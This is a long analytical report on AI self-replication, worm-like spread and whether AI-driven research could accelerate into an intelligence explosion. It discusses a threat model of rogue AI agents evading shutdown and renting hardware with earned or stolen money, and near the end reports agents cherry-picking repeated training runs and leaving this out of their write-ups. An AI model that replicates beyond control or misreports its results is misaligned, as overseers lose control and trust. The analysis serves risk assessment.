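If R is 2 and each generation takes 54 minutes, the tenth generation appears after 9 hours and contains about 1,000 copies. Another ten generations would produce about a million copies, which would need a million more suitable servers. Long before that, many copies would be attacking machines that other copies already held. Once half of the suitable targets are infected, R falls from 2 to 1 and each generation stops being larger than the last. New copies would still appear for a while, and if nobody intervened, the worm would end up on about 80% of the targets.

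By the same arithmetic, defenders can bring an R of 2 below 1 by securing more than half of the targets in advance, and an R of 5 by securing more than 80%. An AI worm might find another way into a patched machine, so a machine counts as secured only if the worm can't enter it at all.

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. Suppose each copy tries four suitable targets, with a one-in-three chance of success each time, so that R is about 1.33. The original copy has a (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, chance of failing all four times and leaving no copies. In other cases, the spread stops after a few generations.

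The total chance of dying out, q, follows from what can happen in each attempt. The attempt fails two-thirds of the time. It succeeds one-third of the time, and the new copy's own descendants then die out with probability q. All four attempts have to end in one of these ways, so

q = (2/3 + q/3)⁴

The solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.43, so the spread would die out by chance about 43% of the time. With six targets per copy, R would be 2 and the probability of dying out would fall to about 13%.

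A single accidental escape may therefore die out even if the system could have spread widely, so a failed outbreak doesn't show that R was below 1. But luck is very unlikely to stop somebody who tries repeatedly. If an attacker released ten originals in the four-target example, the chance that all ten lines would die out is about 1 in 4,500.

### Worms without intelligence

The internet has already had many self-replicating programs, and some of them spread far faster than any AI has in an experiment.

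| | Speed | Reach | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Most of its spread took less than a day | About 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet | Programmers worked out how it spread and published fixes, and administrators cleaned their machines over several days |
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | At least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes | Network operators blocked its traffic, and owners restarted and patched their machines |
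| Three-hop AI chain, 2026 | About 54 minutes a hop | Three prepared servers | The researchers stopped it |
| AI worm on an imitation company network, 2026 | One week | 20.4 of 33 prepared machines on average | The experiment reached its time limit |

Robert Morris, a graduate student, apparently didn't mean to cause damage. His worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. He worried that administrators would fake a yes to keep it out, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. Machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt, which made the worm impossible to miss. Some sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, but this also cut them off from messages explaining how to fix the problem.

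SQL Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. The larger Qwen model is about 300 million times bigger. Slammer spread too fast for people to respond during the first ten minutes, but it was simple and therefore easy to remove. It used one flaw, for which Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, and it stayed only in memory, so restarting a machine deleted it. It could reinfect an unpatched machine within minutes.

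An AI worm, by contrast, would be slow and heavy, which would give defenders time, but it wouldn't depend on one flaw that everyone could patch. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double only every few days. At one doubling every three days, it would grow from one device to two million in about nine weeks. Defenders could do a lot in that time if they noticed the worm early, but owners of cheap television boxes rarely update them, and some manufacturers never issue updates.

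Defenders could lower R in several ways. Anthropic has suggested that internet providers look for television boxes that suddenly send gigabytes of data, according to 华尔街见闻. Governments can require better security in new devices, and Britain has already banned easily guessed default passwords. Companies that host open-weight models could block suspicious downloads, although that wouldn't stop copies that carry their own weights.

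### Rogue replication and the older threat

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in 2024, describes what would happen if AI agents escaped human control and supported themselves. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. The agents could earn or steal money and rent hardware with it, so they would not have to break into every computer they use. They could also spread themselves over many hidden clusters so that closing one would do little harm to the rest. METR saw no decisive barrier to this happening on a very large scale.

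A copy that earns enough to rent a chip doesn't need a vulnerable target. At $1–2 an hour, a suitable chip costs between about $9,000 and $18,000 a year. Americans reported losing about $2.9 billion in 2023 to scams in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier by email. One per cent of that sum would keep roughly 2,000 chips running for a year. However, hardware providers can check customers' identities and close accounts, and police can follow payments. None of the experiments with a full chain of copying tested whether an agent could earn enough to pay its rent under those conditions.

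Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat "less novel than it seems", with good reason. Criminals were running huge networks of hijacked devices before AI could help them, and one such network, Kimwolf, infected more than two million machines, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic estimates a network of that size, with its devices in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model, but would have only about as much total computing power as 40 high-end chips. That many copies would be hard to remove, but they would run slowly and wouldn't amount to a superintelligence.

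The sceptics are also right that every published success depended on prepared targets and on people who wanted the AI to spread. METR's scenario requires much more: R would have to stay above 1 for months while defenders looked for the copies. There is no evidence that any AI could do this in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic seem less concerned than they were, since both have dropped replication from the thresholds that trigger their safeguards.

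The comparison with older worms is only partly reassuring. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. If organisations are that slow to fix a known flaw, they will probably do worse against a worm that can act on a new security notice within days. The early success rates are also rising quickly. If a model fails to spread today, its successor may succeed with the same instructions, as happened between one version of Claude Opus and the next.

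Watkins thinks people who attack others with AI are a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet by themselves. This is probably true, but the two dangers are hard to separate, because a person can start a worm without being able to stop it. Morris lost control of his worm within hours, even though it couldn't learn or look for another way in.

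## Whether improvement would feed on itself

Thorstad agrees with Good's followers that AI can help to improve AI, but they disagree about whether the extra help from each gain outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Economists have studied the same question about ordinary research for decades, and their usual equation needs only one change to describe research by machines.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

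In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described research progress with the equation

new progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of AI software. If a new training method needs half as much compute to produce an equally good model, A has doubled. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or pace, of progress:

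pace = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time A doubles.

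A team of fixed size slows down as the easy ideas run out, so it must keep growing to maintain its pace. AI companies have been hiring fast enough to do this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it has, C, and how efficiently its software uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

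pace = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

When A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The pace therefore rises with every doubling if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so the threshold is r = 1.

Better software can double a company's AI staff but not its human staff, so this argument does not require AI researchers to be cleverer than human ones.

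In this report, r means λ/β, the returns to research effort. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent on A in the equation for new progress. Once AI does the research, that exponent is 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can be far apart. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, the returns to research effort are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.33. If λ is 1 and β is 2, the returns are 0.5 and Ord's exponent is 0.

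### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

If there is no duplication (λ = 1) and the growth rate at the start is g, the time it takes for the pace to rise F-fold is

(1 − 1/F) ÷ (g × (1 − 1/r))

This follows from the equation because 1/pace falls by the same amount, 1 − 1/r, every year. It starts at 1/g and has to reach 1/(F × g).

Recent estimates suggest that AI software becomes about six times as efficient every year. The continuous growth rate g is therefore the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. At r = 1.5, the pace of improvement then becomes ten times as fast in 0.9 ÷ (1.79 × 0.333), or about 1.5 years.

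| r | Pace doubles after | Pace is tenfold after | Total efficiency gain by then | Pace becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 3.0 years | 1,000,000-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 1,000-fold | 1.7 years |
| 1.9 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 130-fold | 1.2 years |

If r = 1, the pace stays at sixfold a year. If r = 0.7, it halves after about 1.3 years and again 2.6 years later.

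At a tenfold pace, sixfold growth would happen ten times in one year, for a total of about 60 million-fold. The growth in the last column is physically impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it. It only shows that the equation must stop working before then.

This example starts when AI can do all the research, and makes the big assumption that progress at that moment is as fast as today's. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. At that rate, the hardware could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies employ thousands of human ones. If λ were 1, replacing 2,000 people with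 20 million AI researchers would immediately make progress 10,000 times faster.

That isn't credible either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that Jones's equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. But even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Jones wrote the equation for whole economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on anything like a 10,000-fold jump.

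### What the estimates of r are worth

Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, think the evidence favours an r above 1. They rely on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. From these they calculate that the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

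In their supplement, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three fields, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of improvement by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings and 17 months, the pace is more than ten times what it was at the start.

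The arithmetic is right, but λ = 1.40 is strangely high, because it means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Even if no work were duplicated, progress would be only twice as fast unless researchers made each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. Even if it is, the timing also depends on λ itself. With the same r, the 17 months become 23 if λ = 1 and 44 if λ = 0.5. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but with λ = 0.5 society would have more than twice as long to notice.

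The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, and the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting published papers. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection that researchers developed for computer vision.

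Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at OpenAI directly. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill assumed that software efficiency tripled each year, which puts r at about 0.96, just under the threshold. With the newer figure of sixfold, r would be about 1.6, so the estimate of past progress can determine whether the calculation predicts an explosion.

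### Rounds of improvement take time

In Jones's equation, improvement is smooth, and every gain goes straight back into the research. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because a company has to find a better method, train a model with it, test the model and put it to work. Salvaggio's howling microphone works in rounds too. Ord points out that if the microphone stood 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the sound would take about a tenth of a second to reach it, and the volume would rise in steps at that interval.

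Ord's main result is about how long these rounds last, which he calls the generation time. Improvement can become infinite by a particular date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the rounds to take a finite total time. The total gain must also be unlimited, but the gains don't have to grow from round to round.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers are responsible for making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is

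2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year computers are infinitely fast. Compare this with rounds that take one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their sum has no limit. About 12,000 rounds would fit into the first ten years, but never infinitely many.

In practice, each round must take some minimum time, because a chip factory needs time to retool. If no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, computers would reach 64 times their starting speed by the end of year four. Their speed would then double every month, multiplying by another 4,096 by the end of year five.

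Ord's result rules out infinite ability, which few people expected anyway, but it is much less reassuring about very fast growth. Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and adds the square of a system's current ability to that ability. A system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and finishes the year above three million, even though the rounds never get shorter.

Ord expects less dramatic growth, in phases. At first, human researchers make progress at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds are about as short as they can get, progress becomes steadily exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Eventually it levels off as improvements run out.

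Nobody knows how high that ceiling is. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before it gets near its limits. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. At r = 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after a million-fold gain in efficiency, so at the low end of their range it would reach that speed just as it hit the ceiling. At r = 1.9, it would reach that speed well before the ceiling.

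Ord also shows that a few years of data can't settle whether an explosion is under way. A process whose monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and kept rising in that way, would never reach infinity, though its early data would look like the start of a process that does. An r above 1 today might also fall below 1 after the next few doublings. The apparent shape of growth can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

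Data, compute for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and long training runs could slow improvement well before it reached any ultimate ceiling. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two of the economists from Cunningham and colleagues' paper, found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks it considered and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

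### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test a new training method to find out whether it works, because they can't tell just by thinking about it. These tests take computer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of models it released. If a company has millions of AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them may end up waiting to run their experiments.

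How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is above 1 if researchers can largely replace compute and below 1 if they can't.

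Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they treated all compute alike, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, so clever researchers could manage with few chips. But as models get bigger, so do the experiments that test ideas at full scale. When they counted only the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero. In that case, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would achieve nothing extra without more large experiments.

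Their data can't show which answer is right. They had only 27 data points, each covering one company for one year. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI. A newer estimate for the same company and year puts research compute closer to nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both answers could be wrong.

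Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which researchers can partly replace compute. With compute fixed, only labour's one-third share of research effort can grow, so they divide every estimate of r by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows instead of exploding. Chan and colleagues leave this adjustment out of their 17-month calculation and say that they ignore compute limits for simplicity.

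Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the best replies. He starts with a version of the objection based on estimates from American manufacturing, where machines and workers can replace each other only to a limited degree. If AI research were the same, unlimited superhuman researchers could speed it up at most about sixfold. Based on estimates from across the economy, the maximum speedup ranges from 2 to 100 times.

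Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Economists measured what happens when the number of workers per machine changes by a factor of about two, not by a factor of a million, and the extra workers were no cleverer than the existing ones. One commenter on his essay added that a company with a single slow researcher could have used the same formula to show that billions of superintelligent researchers would make it only about four times faster.

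Better algorithms let experiments need less computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. This doesn't help if the experiments have to grow along with the largest models. But Davidson points out that the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell sharply over the previous ten years, and progress in algorithms didn't slow down.

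That's a strong point, but the largest models kept getting bigger during those ten years, and some improvements only work well in big models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If companies stopped adding compute, much of that progress might stop too. But researchers may have found methods that suit big models because they were building big models, and with fixed compute they might look for different ones.

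In an essay he says he wrote quickly, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in under a year without extra hardware. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further argument. For example, a company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI earns money that buys more of them. So even if better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, progress may not stall. But chip factories take years to build, so AI would speed up its own improvement more slowly through hardware than through software.

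### Data

Models learn from examples, and companies have already used much of what is on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 there will be too little new text to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, a model can learn from its own correct answers because they can be checked automatically. Much AI research suits this method too, because an agent can change a training program and measure straight away whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks because cells have to grow first.

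The need for data may therefore do more to narrow an explosion than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues show that the abilities AI needs to improve algorithms can accelerate without the broader abilities that matter to the economy. AI might improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at running a hospital. That would still be dangerous in some ways, since breaking into computers is mostly a software skill.

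It could also mislead people who watch only the scores. If a system goes from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 10,000 and then one in a million, the average number of tasks between mistakes grows towards infinity, but the success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9999%. Ord warns that METR's popular measure, the length of task an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could go to infinity for a system that does routine computer work perfectly but still lacks other abilities, such as creativity.

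People who expect rapid improvement reply that AI could filter existing data, write new examples and design better exercises for its successors, so data might improve as fast as everything else. This only partly solves the problem, because it works best where answers are easy to check, which is also where data is least scarce.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90% of the research work instantly, but people still take as long as before to do the other 10%, research becomes only ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, research becomes a hundred times as fast. The tasks that are hardest to hand over to AI therefore limit the speed of research, even when they are a small share of the work.

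A similar problem arises inside the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.01, which makes training slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't yet improve.

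They cite an experiment that fits this pattern. In a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but had nearly stopped finding more by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. It looks as if they could find the easy improvements but not the harder ones. This is one narrow task, though, and later models may do better.

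One reply is that AI will learn the remaining tasks too. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last. Judging which questions are worth asking is an obvious candidate, and research will still need a person as long as even one task is not automated.

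Improvement could start to sustain itself before AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each gain in capability would have to add to research effort for this to happen. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They put the returns to research at about 1, so those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort to keep the loop going, which is about 15% more effort per point. They roughly estimate that recent models add 9% per point, and they think this figure is probably rising.

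### Long training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more. This seems to fit Ord's warning about generation times, because a company that trains each model from scratch for three months can complete at most four rounds a year. To reach the tenfold pace in the earlier example, software would have to become about 88 times as efficient in every round. That is hard to imagine when it became about six times as efficient over the entire past year.

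Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much retraining would slow an explosion. If the first training run takes 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would with no retraining, and lasts more than 10 months except under very extreme assumptions. If the first run takes 30 days, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than 7 months. Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but wouldn't block it. He calls the paper a rough note and has less confidence in it than in his other work.

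Training runs can get shorter, which limits the delay. Daniel Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have always made training more efficient, so each generation could train faster than the last. If a new method halves the compute that training needs, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better model in the same time. But it can't get the full benefit of both, and competition pushes companies towards the better model.

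Developers can also improve a finished model without starting again, by giving it extra training or a better harness. Each round of improvement takes days or even seconds. Ord expects these rounds to stop producing gains quickly when the underlying model stays the same, since a fixed model can find only so many ways to improve its own harness. The open model that edited its own weights did change the underlying model, without a full training run, but eight sessions are too few to show whether it was running out of improvements to make.

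## How fast AI is speeding up AI research now

The best measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the他 true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

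The estimate covers one company and only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. But it measures how fast the models are improving. Most other figures measure how much work gets done, which is a poorer guide to whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the estimate. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

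The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, including scores for models that Anthropic never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that knowing when most employees got access to these models helped place them on the same timeline as public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's set of re-plots of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. METR found this to be 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that the earlier rate was about 15 points a year.

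METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The result depends heavily on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks, because capability has no natural unit. If the index places the hardest tasks very far apart, the newest models seem to have improved a lot, because they are the ones that solve those tasks.

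When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Outsiders can't check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see, and METR's team wasn't unanimous.

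### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

Part of the rise could be a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models were much stronger than the Opus models before them, and such a jump can steepen a trend line even if the pace is the same before and after it. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later trend was still 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the earlier one. METR also thought that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that somebody who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a one-off.

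A lasting change needn't come from AI doing research, though. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment with a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic had no similar acceleration until late 2025, when it may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training.

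This objection is serious because it explains why each company sped up only once. If AI agents were now doubling the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. METR answers in part that several causes overlapped. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

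METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the increase, but it is less sure about other explanations. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

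If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With the all-developer figure of 1.4, that would fall to about 1.3-fold. Either increase would be large for a technology that had barely contributed to AI research two years earlier.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase in May, up from a few percent in February 2025. The company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

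Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. A model may write 300 lines where a good programmer would have written 100, and the extra 200 add no value. People also ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, which are presumably worth less on average than the ones they would have written anyway. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

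Anthropic found that human code review became the new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and it now has an automated reviewer check every change. The company tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past failures of its website and found that it would have caught about a third of them.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold figure implies that researchers' total output more than doubled, even after allowing for the parts of research that aren't coding. Suppose, for example, that code and all other work count equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code, with no more of anything else, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output doubles. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree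 with his conclusion.

Anthropic also reported results on research itself:

- It gave nine Claude agents a problem in AI safety and let them choose and run their own experiments. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of the gap between the starting result and the target. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.
- At difficult points in real research sessions, it compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude did as well or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.
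- It regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

Anthropic chose which results to publish, nobody audited them, and they appeared days after the company filed to go public. The comparison with two researchers is also less impressive than it sounds, because 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a normal week. But $18,000 is still a low price for such a result.

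*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people giving only high-level supervision, up from under 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time that August. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day worked by a human researcher.

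A quarter of the work doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress, because the tasks that people keep may matter most. People at both companies still set the overall direction, but they also slow the agents down. Anthropic says that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without those waits, a session would take about a fifth as long, so the company has a strong reason to hand over more decisions.

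### How much faster researchers would have to work

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In Anthropic's June poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, the average answer was about 12 times. METR (2026) ran a broader survey in the spring, and the median estimates were that AI increased the value of respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times and their speed threefold.

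People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up trial, METR (2026) probably underestimated the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

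Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a literal fourfold gain, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep using AI or to give it up and have all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the researchers must have become much more than twice as fast. AI models improve because companies use more compute and because researchers find better methods. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, so better methods have to account for all the extra speed. If compute and methods each supplied half of the earlier progress, methods have to supply three times as much as before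 (1.5 instead of 0.5) to double the total. If methods already supplied two-thirds, they have to supply 2.5 times as much.

AI doesn't give researchers more chips for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner.

That figure assumes that progress really doubled and that AI caused nearly all of the increase. The table applies the same steps to a wider range of estimates and attributes only 80% of the increase to AI. It leaves out the adjustment for easy ideas.

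| Measured pace of progress | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Required pace of new methods | Required speed of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.2 to 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.3 to 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 3.4 to 4.2 times | 12 to 18 times |

Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the staff's answer of 12. But modest changes in the assumptions would produce figures that fit other answers too. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the number. If better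 algorithms supplied 80% of earlier progress, researchers would need to work only 3.6 times as fast in the scenario in the table's middle row, which is close to the June poll result.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If compute for experiments counts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the middle row would require researchers to work 9 to 15 times as fast. So METR's result probably means that researchers are working several times as fast, but we can't tell from it whether the speedup is 3 times or 15.

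### When agents work alone

Most of this acceleration comes from AI helping people. AI does much worse when it has to find something new without them.

The research group Epoch AI tested this by asking agents to match a discovery they had never seen. The discovery was a training technique from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got a starting program and 3,000 hours on a high-end chip, but no internet access. They had to devise a new technique, test it and beat a strong existing method.

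GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, say that a generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied earlier methods. Two newer models had probably read the human paper during training but still didn't match its result, so they had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

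Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If luck typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's barely did. A person would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

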